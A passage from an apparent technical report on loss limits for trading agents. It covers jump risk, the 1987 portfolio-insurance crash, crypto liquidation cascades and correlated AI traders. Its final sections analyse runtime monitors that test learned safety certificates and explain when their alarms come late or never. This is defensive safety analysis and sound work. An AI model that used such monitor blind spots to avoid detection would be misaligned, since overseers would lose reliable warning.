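Volatility enters the formula in the same way as the multiple, so underestimating it by half also makes the calculated probability eight times too low. The franc is an extreme example of such an underestimate. An agent that took −1.3% as the worst return held 77 times its cushion in euros. Using the calm years' volatility of 0.07%, the Student-t formula gives this agent a breach probability of 0.8% a year and implies a 14.4% fall about once in 170,000 years. The formula's heavy tail corrects the shape of the distribution, but it does not correct a volatility estimate that was too low because the central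 bank had suppressed the exchange rate's movements.

### Portfolio insurance with jumps

Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, derived the gap risk for an investor who trades continuously. They start from a paradox. If prices never jump, a cushion rule never breaks its floor at any multiple, so an investor could raise the expected return without limit and without risk. Fund managers know that this is false, and Cont and Tankov therefore let the price jump at random times. In their model,

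P(breach within T years) = 1 − exp(−T × Λ(m)),

where Λ(m) is the expected number of jumps per year that cut the price by at least 1/m. Continuous movements and smaller jumps do not appear in the formula, because the investor can always adjust after them.

A jump model fitted to ten years of daily prices ending in December 2006 gives a multiple of about 5.5 for Microsoft and 6 for General Motors at a 5% probability of a breach over five years. These multiples are much lower than the 12 and 18 in the earlier examples without jumps, although the floor is a guaranteed sum in all these cases.

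The result depends heavily on the assumed tail. Cont and Tankov's model assumes that the sizes of jumps in the log price follow an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail than a power law. They consider this realistic because the fitted curve matches the data well. Their parameters for Microsoft imply a volatility of 39% a year. If daily returns instead followed a Student-t distribution with the same volatility, a multiple of 5.5 would give a 48% probability of a breach over five years, about ten times their figure. The ten years of Microsoft prices contain too few falls of 18% to decide between the two distributions.

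The average loss after a breach can also be large. For the Microsoft fund, with a multiple of 5 and a three-year horizon, it almost equals the initial investment. Microsoft has a high expected return in the model, so the cushion tends to grow before the jump, and the exposure grows five times as fast. An agent whose loss limit is measured from its starting value has the same problem, since past profits enlarge its cushion. A drawdown limit restrains the cushion's growth because the floor rises with the peak.

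### Small moves and large jumps

The same separation works for policies that do not follow a cushion rule. The owner chooses a cut-off, such as a daily fall of 15%, and counts any larger fall as a breach. Then

P(breach) ≤ P(breach without a larger fall) + P(at least one larger fall).

For the first term, the owner can replace every return beyond the cut-off with zero and apply an ordinary certificate, because the replacement changes nothing on paths without such a fall. This bounds the losses, so all the moments required for the certificate are finite. For the second term, the owner needs only the probability of a large fall. The daily probability of such a fall is the allowance c in a barrier certificate.

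In the earlier example for Freedman's inequality, an account of 100 was allowed to lose at most 10 from its starting value, and always held 20 worth of an asset with a daily volatility of 1%. The table adds the probability of a larger fall under the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. All figures are for one year.

| Cut-off | Bound for small moves | Chance of a larger fall | Total bound |
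|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| 15% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 8.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 12.2% | 0.2% | 12.4% |

The best cut-off is near 15%. With that cut-off, dropping the earlier assumption that losses are bounded raises the bound of 2.2% by about five percentage points. Part of the increase comes from overcounting, because the calculation treats every fall larger than 15% as a breach, even though the account loses only 3 of its cushion of 10 in a 15% fall.

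The owner still has to estimate the probability of a large jump. Decades of prices from many companies give a rough idea for an ordinary share, but there is no comparable sample for the end of a central bank's policy. An owner who thought in 2014 that the SNB had a 10% chance of dropping the minimum rate within a year could not have obtained a total bound below 10% with this method, unless the cut-off was larger than the expected jump. Such an owner would have done better to hold a position that could survive the jump. With a multiple of 3, even the 29% fall at the worst moment of the day would have left about an eighth of the cushion.

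### Models that include the jumps

*Fractional Risk Analysis of Stochastic Systems with Jumps and Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the probability of staying in the safe set until time T directly instead of bounding it. Sun, Wang and colleagues replace the normally distributed shocks of continuous-time models with α-stable ones, which produce jumps of every size and have a tail index between 0 and 2. Their systems can also stay still for long random periods, a form of memory. They prove that the probability solves a deterministic equation. One solution covers every starting point and horizon, whereas a simulation needs a new run for each.

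The answer is exact, so it avoids the looseness of Ville's inequality, but the theorem assumes that the designer knows the system's average motion, the strength of the noise and the index of the jumps. The experiments compare the equation with simulations that use the same values, so they test the mathematics but not whether the model fits any market. An index below 2 also means infinite variance. Tails this heavy may suit some emerging-market currencies, but they are heavier than those estimated for US share indices. If the model matched the probability of moderate falls in those indices, it would overstate the probability of very large ones.

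### Limiting losses by contract

An owner can also pay someone else to bear the loss from a jump. A put option that pays out if the asset falls by more than 1/m before the agent can trade would cover the whole shortfall of a cushion rule. Under the Student-t distribution with a multiple of m = 10, such daily cover pays out about 0.26% of the exposure per year on average. A seller would charge more than this to compensate for the risk and for the chance that the model is wrong.

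Funds have used several contracts of this kind. Cont and Tankov describe "crash notes", which pay investors extra interest, but investors lose part of their money if the fund's portfolio drops by more than about 5%. The published version of their paper, *Constant proportion portfolio insurance in presence of jumps in asset prices* (2009), adds a method for hedging gap risk with options. In *Managing gap risks in iCPPI for life insurance companies*, Kalife, Goudenege and Mouti weigh the costs and benefits of similar options for insurers.

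A contract replaces an assumption about the market with an assumption that the seller can pay when many customers claim at once. Before the shock, FXCM had promised to cancel its customers' negative balances. US rules forbid currency dealers from making such a promise, and the CFTC cited FXCM's promise in its complaint. By contrast, ESMA (2018), the EU's markets regulator, required firms to protect retail traders from negative balances on contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price changes. It gave the franc shock as an example of why traders need this protection. The rule limits a client's liability to the funds in the trading account. The client can still lose the whole account, so an owner with a 10% loss limit needs further protection.

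An unlevered holding no larger than the loss limit cannot breach it, even if no one is selling francs. With an account of 100 in francs and a 10% limit, an agent that held 10 worth of euros would have lost 1.4 at the reference rate on 15 January, and could not have lost more than 10 at any price. The account's currency matters, because an agent with an account in euros that borrowed and sold 10 worth of francs would have had a similar-looking position but no ceiling on its possible loss.

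## Portfolio insurance in the crash of October 1987

A barrier certificate, like every other bound described so far, assumes that the agent's trades do not affect the market's returns. This is nearly true for one small account, but it was false in October 1987 for American institutions that used similar trading rules to protect at least $60 billion of shares, because their own sales pushed prices down.

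### A floor held by selling futures

Portfolio insurance was a service for pension funds that wanted to own shares but limit their losses, usually to 5% or 10%. Two finance professors at Berkeley, Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, devised it. In 1981 they and John O'Brien founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates (LOR) to sell it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leland O'Brien's Image Marred in 'Meltdown'* (1987). LOR's computer calculated how a client should divide its money between shares and safe assets at each level of the market. The formulas copied the payoff of a put option but, like the cushion rule, they meant selling shares after the market fell and buying them after it rose.

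Most portfolio insurers traded S&P 500 futures instead of shares. Selling these futures makes money when the index falls, so a fund can cut its exposure quickly and cheaply while keeping its shares. Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987) estimated that insured assets grew from about $15 billion to perhaps $60 billion in two years. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, put the total at $60 to $90 billion. It also found that pension funds with portfolio insurance typically bought more shares because they expected to be able to get out of the market in time.

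Rubinstein, one of the method's inventors, wrote in 1985 that its projected returns assumed no price jumps during large market moves, as Fridson points out in *Postscript*. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) cites a Wall Street Journal article that warned of the danger of many funds selling together a week before the crash.

### From Wednesday to Tuesday

Share prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after an unexpectedly large trade deficit and a bill in Congress to end tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down about 10%. The Brady Commission calculated that after such a fall, a typical insurance formula required sales of more than 20% of a portfolio, which came to at least $12 billion across all insured portfolios. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that the insurers still had most of their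 selling to do, and some sold ahead of them.

On Monday 19 October, portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures, and three of them sold nearly $2 billion of shares. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% and S&P 500 futures fell 29%. Arbitrageurs normally keep share and futures prices close by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That afternoon the stock exchange's order system became too slow for them to do this, and futures fell far below the value of the shares. An insurer still selling futures therefore got a lower price than the index showed.

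Some clients' portfolios fell far below their floors. San Diego Gas & Electric had a 5% loss limit on its $350 million pension fund, which lost 17% to 20%, the Los Angeles Times reported. LOR sold 2,000 futures contracts that Monday but needed to sell at least three times as many. The manager of a $65 million Kidder Peabody fund had moved entirely into cash on Friday and avoided the crash. Another client, the Auto Club of Southern California, overrode the computer's instruction to sell on Monday because it expected a rebound.

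Accounts differ on how often portfolio insurance programs missed their floors. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, wrote that most programs stayed above their minimum returns, although many did worse than expected. Bruce Jacobs, a longstanding critic, said that the strategy "universally failed" to protect its floors, as quoted in Pensions & Investments' *Jacobs blames portfolio insurance* (1997). The Kidder Peabody fund is a counterexample to Jacobs's claim, but Rubinstein was defending his own product. Rubinstein thought that results depended mainly on how much a fund had already sold before Monday. If so, the successful funds kept their floors mainly because they had sold before the others.

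### How selling leads to more selling

Consider a group of investors with a combined cushion C who hold m times that amount in shares. If prices fall by a fraction x, their holdings shrink to mC(1 − x) and their cushion shrinks to C(1 − mx). The rule now permits only m times the smaller cushion, so they must sell the difference:

mC(1 − x) − mC(1 − mx) = m(m − 1)Cx.

The proof for a single account assumes that this sale leaves the price unchanged. But somebody has to buy the shares, and buyers usually want a lower price for a large amount. The resulting price movement is called market impact. Let λ be the fraction by which the price falls for each unit of money sold (it has nothing to do with the exponent in the power certificate). The sale then lowers prices by a further gx, where

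g = λm(m − 1)C.

That fall forces another sale, which lowers prices by g²x, and so on. If g is below 1, the falls add up to

x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g).

The Brady Commission's rule of thumb, that insurers sell 20% of their holdings after prices fall 10%, corresponds to m = 3, because the fraction of holdings sold is (m − 1)x. Insured shares of $60 billion then imply a cushion of $20 billion. If every $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5%, g is 0.005 × 3 × 2 × 20, or 0.6. If bad news cuts prices by 5%, the insurers sell $6 billion, which lowers prices by another 3%. They then sell $3.6 billion more, which lowers prices by another 1.8%, and so on. The total fall is 5% / (1 − 0.6), or 12.5%.

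This total is exact if all the sales happen at the final price. If the insurers adjust after every round, their cushion is smaller each time, and the total is about 10.5%. The formula fails as g approaches 1, because the predicted fall then grows without limit, while investors can't sell more than they own. It also treats λ as constant, although buyers tend to withdraw in a panic.

### Why one agent's bound fails for many

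An agent with a multiple of 3 breaches its floor only if prices fall by more than a third before it can trade. If many agents use the same rule and all sell at the final price, the outside shock only has to reach (1 − g)/3, because their own sales cause the rest of the fall. In the table, the multiple is fixed at 3 and the market impact at 0.5% per $1 billion, and only the amount of money following the rule varies.

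| Shares held under the rule | g | Total fall after a 5% shock | Shock that uses up the cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small account | 0 | 5.0% | 33.3% |
| $15 billion | 0.15 | 5.9% | 28.3% |
| $30 billion | 0.30 | 7.1% | 23.3% |
| $60 billion | 0.60 | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| $90 billion | 0.90 | floor broken | 3.3% |

The effect on the breach probability is larger still. If agents trade once a day and the outside shocks follow the Student-t distribution used for gap risk, with a daily volatility of 1% and a tail index of 3, a lone agent has a 0.14% chance of a breach within a year. With $60 billion under the same rule, each agent's chance is 2.2%, about 16 times as high, even though its policy, its floor and the distribution of outside shocks are unchanged.

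The expected value of the danger score B depends on tomorrow's price, which depends on the cushions and multiples of everyone who will have to sell. A correct certificate would need to include these in its state, or at least an upper limit on them. An owner cannot observe them, and past prices come from years when fewer people may have used the rule. Sanford Grossman, who later derived the continuous-time drawdown rule with Zhou, argued in a 1987 working paper that this ignorance itself creates volatility, because traders who don't know how much selling is programmed don't set aside the money to absorb it.

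### How much of the crash the insurers caused

Estimates of portfolio insurers' share of futures trading on 19 October differ partly because they measure total volume differently. The Brady Commission put the share at over 40%, but it excluded trading by the exchange's market makers. The insurers' 34,500 contracts were about 21% of the day's full volume of 162,000. That is within the 12% to 24% range in *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which uses regulators' data on large traders.

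However, the insurers' share of trading does not determine how far prices moved, which depends on λ. Leland and Rubinstein argued in 1988 that the insurers had sold only 0.2% of the value of the US stock market that day, which could hardly have cut prices by 20%. On the conventional view, selling 1% of the market lowers prices by at most about 1%. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) counts $13.75 billion of insurers' sales over four days, or 0.63% of the market, so the conventional estimate of their effect is a fall of 0.63%. The paper's own estimate is 16.8%, about half of the Dow's 32% fall from Wednesday to Tuesday.

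Their formula comes from about 400,000 orders for US shares between 2001 and 2005. To apply it to the whole market, they measure time by trading activity instead of by the clock. By that measure, one day in index futures corresponds to 225 days in a less liquid share, so an order for 5% of a day's volume is effectively far larger in futures than in that share.

With m = 3 and a cushion of $20 billion, the conventional estimate of λ gives a g of 0.055, so a 10% fall would grow only to 10.6%. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate gives a g of about 1.5, so each round of selling would be larger than the one before. The two estimates of the effect on prices differ by a factor of 27, although both sides roughly agree on how much the insurers sold.

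Neither estimate of λ is secure. For the five crashes that Kyle and Obizhaeva study, their predictions range from an eighth of the actual fall to almost twice it. The conventional predictions never reach 6% of the actual fall, but they could still be right, because bad news also lowers prices. Both sides also had a stake in the question, since Leland and Rubinstein had sold portfolio insurance and Kyle had worked for the Brady Commission.

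Carlson recounts that regulators also disagreed. The Securities and Exchange Commission listed several ways the insurers could have harmed the market. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, concluded that the insurers contributed significantly to the selling, but that this did not explain the size of the crash. The acting head of the CFTC said that trading records did not fit the theory of a downward spiral.

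Tuesday's trading is some of the best evidence for a feedback loop between portfolio insurers' selling and falling prices. At 12:15 the exchange in Chicago suspended futures trading, which kept most of the insurers out of the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The suspension also removed the alarmingly low futures prices from traders' screens, so the insurers' absence may not account for the whole recovery. London provides some evidence against the feedback loop, because shares there were down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York had opened, although part of that fall was a delayed reaction after a storm had kept the London market closed on Friday.

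The insurers most likely amplified a fall that began for other reasons. If g was about 1.5, they also limited the damage by selling less than their formulas required. By Friday they had made only a third of the required sales, which would have reduced the effective g to about 0.5. The Brady Commission estimated that the insurers' formulas required $20 to $30 billion of sales over the episode. By Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, sales of that size would have lowered prices by 23% to 33% on their own. The trades that could have protected San Diego's floor would have lowered prices further for everyone else.

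### Forced sales of cryptocurrency in October 2025

In many crypto markets, the exchange itself does the selling. Traders there use perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that allow a large position on a small deposit. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that a price fall of about 10% wipes out a $1,000 deposit on a $10,000 position. To stay solvent, the exchange closes losing positions by force. These sales can lower the price enough that the exchange closes the next trader's position too.

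On 10 October 2025 the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). One of the exchanges, Hyperliquid, publishes every forced trade, so researchers can measure g directly instead of inferring it from assumptions about m and C. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) multiplies the price impact of each dollar sold by the dollars of forced sales that a given price fall triggers.

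The result was 0.03 on the day before, 0.195 in the first half hour of the crash and 0.14 in the next fifty minutes. A separate calculation divides the $733 million of forced sales that reached the order book over nearly 16 hours by the $644 million (88%) that reached it in the first half hour. The ratio of 1.14 implies a g of 0.12. The crash on this exchange was therefore mostly one large wave of liquidations, followed by a much smaller one.

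The figure is low partly because Hyperliquid has a backstop fund that takes over failing positions without selling them on the order book. The fund absorbed 63% of the forced sales, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Garcia Seuma expects g to be higher on exchanges without such a fund, and cautions that a low g on one exchange does not rule out feedback across all of them, since they share the same prices.

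The measurements also show that λ is unstable. Late in the crash, a dollar of sales moved the price about 24 times as much as it had the day before. This did not make g explode, because few positions were left to liquidate by then. In several crashes since 2022, pre-crash estimates of g did not predict the severity of the crash, so an owner could not have relied on them to decide when to reduce an agent's positions.

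*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid also closed about $2.05 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging. An exchange uses this procedure when it cannot cover the losing traders' debts, and closes the positions of traders on the winning side. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that Binance and other large exchanges did the same that day. An agent that owned one coin and had sold another short as a hedge could lose the hedge and keep the falling coin. No filter on the agent's orders can prevent this change in exposure, because it happens without the agent making a trade.

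### AI agents that sell together

Regulators have so far treated similar behaviour among AI traders mainly as a risk they cannot yet measure. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, told the G20 in October 2025 that market correlations are among the AI-related risks that are hardest to monitor, because data are scarce (Bloomberg Law, *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025).

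In June 2026 FSB members discussed sound practices for using AI in finance, and expressed concern that several shocks at once could set off multiple weaknesses in the financial system (Financial Stability Board (2026)). In a letter to the G20 on 31 August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned about growing leverage in financial markets and about frontier AI models (summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026)). Leverage matters for the feedback because g grows roughly with the square of m.

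In 1987 several competing firms ran their own insurance programs, and they sold together because falling prices shrank all their clients' cushions at once. AI agents with different neural networks but similar drawdown limits would do the same whenever their safety filters were binding. If the filters depend on volatility, a rise in volatility can also force sales. BRaG's filter permits an exposure of 10.5 times the cushion at a daily volatility of 1%, but only about 5 times at 2%. When volatility doubles, an agent at its maximum exposure has to sell about half its holdings even if it has lost nothing, and other agents that estimate volatility from the same prices have to sell too.

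Holding different assets may not help much either. In six of the seven crypto crashes that Garcia Seuma studied, the average correlation between coins jumped to between 0.85 and 0.90.

There is also reason to doubt this, because agents that stay well below their permitted exposure don't have to sell after a fall, and some investors buy. For an investor who keeps 60% of wealth in shares, the cushion is the whole of that wealth and m is 0.6, so the formula m(m − 1)Cx gives a negative result, which means the investor buys. After a 10% fall, $500 billion managed this way would buy $12 billion of shares, as much as the 1987 formulas required the insurers to sell by Friday. These purchases help only if the investors act as fast as the sellers. The low g measured on Hyperliquid is another reason for doubt, although both that crash and the one in 1987 involved fixed rules, so neither is direct evidence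 about learned policies.

An owner can avoid contributing to the feedback by setting m to 1, which makes the required sale, m(m − 1)Cx, zero. That multiple also protects an unlevered holding through any gap.

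## Monitors that test a learned certificate in use

A certificate that was true when it was computed can become false when the market changes, as happened with portfolio insurance in 1987, and a certificate learned from data may have been false from the start. Two papers from October 2026 describe software that tests a certificate while the system is running and raises an alarm when the evidence against it is strong enough. The tests limit false alarms very well, but in trading many breaches would occur before the alarm.

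### Why a learned certificate may be false

Engineers often train a neural network to compute the danger score B for a complicated system. During training, they check the certificate's conditions at sampled states and correct the network where a condition fails. But the expected score must not rise from any state within the limit, and they check only some of those states.

Cao and colleagues trained a policy and a certificate together for a simulated oscillator, then found a single state that invalidates the certificate. The danger score there is at most 0.1266, but its expected value one step later is at least 0.1328. They needed the oscillator's equations and the distribution of its noise to find this state, and nobody has either for a market.

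The deployed system can also differ from the one that produced the training data. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) learn certificates from sampled runs of a reinforcement-learning policy. Their guarantee assumes that the sampled runs are representative of runs in deployment. For an agent trained on share prices from 2015 to 2019, that assumption failed in March 2020.

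### What a sample can prove beforehand

Some guarantees are possible when only the distribution of the shocks is unknown. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system's equations are known and that the shocks are independent, identically distributed and bounded. A small trading account roughly fits the first assumption, because its value follows a known formula once the asset's return is given.

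Their first method looks for a function h that is positive in a certified region and shrinks by at most 1% per step under every sampled shock. If h is linear in its m adjustable coefficients, the required number of samples is

M ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m).

The system then stays in the region for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. This bound holds with confidence 1 − δ, where δ limits the chance of having drawn a misleading sample. In one example, with ε at 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, the guaranteed probability of five safe steps is 95%. The example uses a polynomial of degree four in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, so it needs 4,382 samples. An alternative proof allows more general functions, but the same example would need about 66,000 samples, and the guarantee would cover only one step from a given state.

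Guaranteeing a breach probability below 5% over a 252-day trading year instead of five steps, with the same confidence and 15 coefficients, takes about 215,000 daily returns, or 850 years of trading. The 2,910 days in Hsieh's stock and bond data would guarantee only a 2% chance of a year without a breach. The search can also fail altogether. Wu and colleagues found no certified region for a jet engine model with strong noise, even with ε at 0.99.

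Their second method tests the expected-value condition directly. It replaces the unknown expectation with a sample average plus a safety margin τ, and needs

M ≥ (U/τ)² × (2R + √(2 ln(1/δ)))²

samples, where U limits the size of the coefficients and R limits the size of the terms they multiply. With U at 8 and τ at 0.01, that is at least 20.9 million samples, again for a single step. The margin also weakens the certificate. In one example it raised the permitted increase per step from 0.0007 to 0.0107. Even if the guarantee extended to many steps, an allowance of 0.0107 would make the bound useless after 94 of them.

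### Why some limit on the tails is unavoidable

The formula contains R because no method can do without a limit of this kind. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, considered any family of distributions that have finite means, include every possible mean, and can be mixed without leaving the family. All distributions with finite variance form such a family. Their theorem has two consequences:

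- If a test wrongly rejects "the mean is zero" with probability at most α for every distribution in the family, it also detects any other mean with probability at most α. Ignoring the data and rejecting at random would do as well.
- If a confidence interval always has finite ends, its probability of containing the true mean can be arbitrarily close to zero for some distributions in the family.

The proof mixes a distribution with a tiny probability of an extreme value. If that probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n observations will probably not contain the extreme value, so it looks like a sample from the original distribution. But a sufficiently extreme value can give the mixture any mean.

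The same thing can happen to a danger score. Suppose the score falls by 0.0001 on an ordinary day but has a 1-in-100,000 chance each day of jumping by 20. Its expected value rises by about 0.0001 a day, so the certificate is false. Yet ten years of data have a 97.5% chance of containing no jump, in which case they would show the score falling every day.

More data does not remove the problem, because for any sample size there is a rarer and larger jump. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that the theorem also covers sampling plans that decide when to stop as the data arrive. A finite variance is not enough either. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains that the statistician must know an upper bound on some moment in advance.

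Capping the score at 1 means that a jump in the example adds at most 0.00001 to the expected daily change, so the score still falls on average. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, give valid confidence intervals for quantities between 0 and 1. These intervals can still be too wide to help. An owner needs 119 years of trading days without a jump from near 0 to 1 to show with 95% confidence that the daily chance of one is below 0.0001.

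However, data can refute a certificate even without a cap on the danger score, because the score is never negative. If the expected score is supposed to be at most 0.01, a score of 1 or more is strong evidence that it is higher, because by Markov's inequality such a score would have at most a 1% chance of occurring. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies tests of this kind for nonnegative data whose variance may be infinite. Without a cap, though, data can never show that the expected score is low enough.

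### Betting against the certificate

A monitor places imaginary bets that the danger score will rise. It starts with wealth of 1 and, after each step, multiplies that wealth by

1 + λ × (new score − old score).

The monitor must set the stake λ, which is zero or more, before the new score is known. With a stake of 2, the monitor's wealth grows by 10% if the score rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and shrinks by 10% if it falls to 0.15. Wealth cannot become negative if λ is never more than 1 divided by the old score.

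If the certificate is true, the expected change in the score is zero or less, so no choice of stakes can make the monitor's wealth grow on average. The wealth is then a test supermartingale, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, its probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% cap on false alarms. The cap holds however long the monitor runs.

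The cap holds for any rule that chooses the stakes in advance, but detection depends heavily on the rule. The simplest rule is to always stake the maximum. The monitor's wealth is then the current score divided by the starting score, so with a 5% cap the alarm sounds when the score reaches 20 times its starting value. If the score starts above 0.05, the alarm can't sound before the score passes 1. In the earlier example of an agent that stakes 1 on each bet with a cushion of 10, the score starts at 0.134 and is 1 at the floor, so the alarm would never sound before the agent reached the floor.

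Cao and colleagues instead set the stake to the sum of recent changes in the score divided by the sum of the squares of those changes. The monitor bets nothing if the first sum is negative. Older changes count for less, because otherwise an early fall in the score could hide a later rise.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, extend the method to many other kinds of certificate and to continuous time. Their monitor divides its starting wealth among several betting rules, because nobody knows beforehand which will work best. It keeps some wealth in reserve to start new rules that have no earlier losses. Some rules give more weight to recent steps, and others to steps that began in similar states. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the probability of an alarm before the certificate's condition first fails is at most α.

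### Experiments on robots and other machines

Neither paper tests its monitor on a market. Cao and colleagues simulated a simple system with a valid certificate, running 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting points with a 5% cap on the false-alarm rate. The highest rate from any starting point was 0.9% with their betting rule and 4.8% with the maximum stake.

The oscillator's invalid certificate was a harder test. Without a monitor, 42.9% of runs left the safe set within 400 steps. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so in more than half of the unsafe runs the alarm came too late or not at all. An alarm also doesn't always mean that a run will leave the safe set. In another simulated system, extra noise invalidated the certificate and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none left the safe set.

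They also monitored a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In 180 runs, they introduced faults such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand. An alarm locked the arm. They used an alarm level that starts low and rises during the run. This gave earlier warnings but raised the cap on false alarms from 10% to 27%.

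| Alarm level | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 83 of 180 |
| Starts low and rises | 19 |
| Constant | 40 |
| Starts high and falls | 65 |

Some faults pushed the arm out of its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

Giacobbe and colleagues measured how long detection takes when a fault develops in a controlled system, counting from the start of the fault or from the first visit to a state where the certificate fails. The table shows results for the monitor that gives more weight to similar states, with a 5% cap on false alarms and 50 runs per setting.

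| System and fault | Share of steps where the condition fails | Runs with an alarm | Median delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | none |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 16 | under half detected |
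| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 2,264 |

The weakened linear controller is the case most like a trading agent that has lost some of its edge. With a 5% reduction in control, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but two thirds of runs raised no alarm because the effect was small compared with the noise. Monitors that ignored similarity between states did much worse on the building, missing both faults in all 50 runs.

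### How long it takes to detect a lost edge

An owner could run a monitor on a trading agent's account without needing a model of the market. For example, the certificate for the agent that stakes 1 per bet is true only if the agent wins with probability 0.55 or more. If the true probability is 0.52, the expected danger score rises by 1.2% per bet.

The best monitor is a Kelly bettor that treats the certificate's probabilities as the odds. If it knows that the true probability is 0.52, it multiplies its wealth by 0.52/0.55 after each win by the agent and by 0.48/0.45 after each loss. These are the multipliers that result from staking 30% of the permitted maximum. Its expected log-winnings per bet are

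0.52 × ln(0.52/0.55) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.45) = 0.00181.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those in the certificate, and no other stake gives a higher figure. An alarm requires wealth of 20, whose logarithm is 3.00. By Wald's identity, the average logarithm of wealth at the alarm equals 0.00181 times the average number of bets. The average is therefore at least

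ln 20 / 0.00181 ≈ 1,650 bets,

or about six and a half years at one bet per trading day. A real monitor would take longer, because it would have to learn from the results how much to stake. The maximum stake would be far too high here. The logarithm of the monitor's wealth would fall by 0.008 per bet on average, so its wealth would typically shrink even though the certificate is false.

The detection delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the change. A fall from 0.55 to 0.54 takes nearly 15,000 bets to detect, while a fall to 0.50, which removes the edge, takes about 600. Loosening the cap on false alarms helps less. A 20% cap lowers the alarm threshold from 20 to 5, but detecting a fall to 0.52 still takes about 890 bets.

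Most breaches would come much sooner. At a true probability of 0.52, the agent has a 45% chance of ever reaching its floor, instead of the certified 13.4%, and takes 250 bets on average when it does. The monitor gains faster than usual on these losing runs, but the account has at most ten more losses than wins when it reaches the floor. That many net losses can't trigger an alarm until the 567th bet, and about nine in ten breaches happen before then. A monitor with a higher fixed stake could raise the alarm somewhat earlier on losing runs, but never before about the 370th bet.

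### Jumps that arrive without warning

A price gap can breach the loss limit in a single step. If the danger score is 0.01 and a price jump takes the account through its floor, the score rises to at least 1. A monitor with the maximum stake multiplies its wealth by 100 and will probably raise an alarm, but only after the loss has occurred. A monitor that had stopped betting because the score had been falling would gain nothing and might not raise an alarm.

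Better betting rules cannot solve this. Suppose the certificate is true except that it ignores a rare jump whose timing is independent of earlier prices. Until the jump, the account behaves exactly as it would in a market without jumps, where the certificate is true and any alarm is false. The cap on false alarms therefore also limits the chance of a warning before the jump, so with a 5% cap, at least 95% of such jumps arrive without warning.

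The Swiss franc shock was close to this case. A certificate based on the 500 calm trading days before the shock would probably have passed every test until it failed on the morning of the shock.

### What a silent monitor leaves open

A monitor that never raises an alarm also meets any cap on false alarms. To bound the chance of a missed alarm, the owner has to assume how badly the certificate fails and for how long. Giacobbe and colleagues prove such a bound for a monitor with a constant stake. Scale each change in the danger score so that it always lies between −1 and 1, and suppose its expected value is at least ε at every step. The monitor then raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

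(8/ε²) × ln(1/(αργ))

steps, where ρ is the wealth with which it starts. For the bets with a true winning probability of 0.52, ε is 0.055. Even a 50% chance of detection is guaranteed only after about 9,900 bets, six times the average for the best monitor.

The cap on false alarms also applies only to one continuous run. If an owner restarts the monitor every morning with a 5% cap, it could raise an average of up to 12 or 13 false alarms a year against a valid certificate. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted probability among the runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over a year of 252 trading days, the daily alarm level would have to rise from 20 to 5,040, which makes missed alarms more likely. A monitor that runs all year without restarting can keep the level at 20.

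A monitor tests the certificate only in the states the account visits. If an account with a 10% drawdown limit has never been more than 2% below its peak, its monitor has produced no evidence about how the agent would behave at an 8% drawdown.

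## Retail AI trading agents and their account limits in 2026

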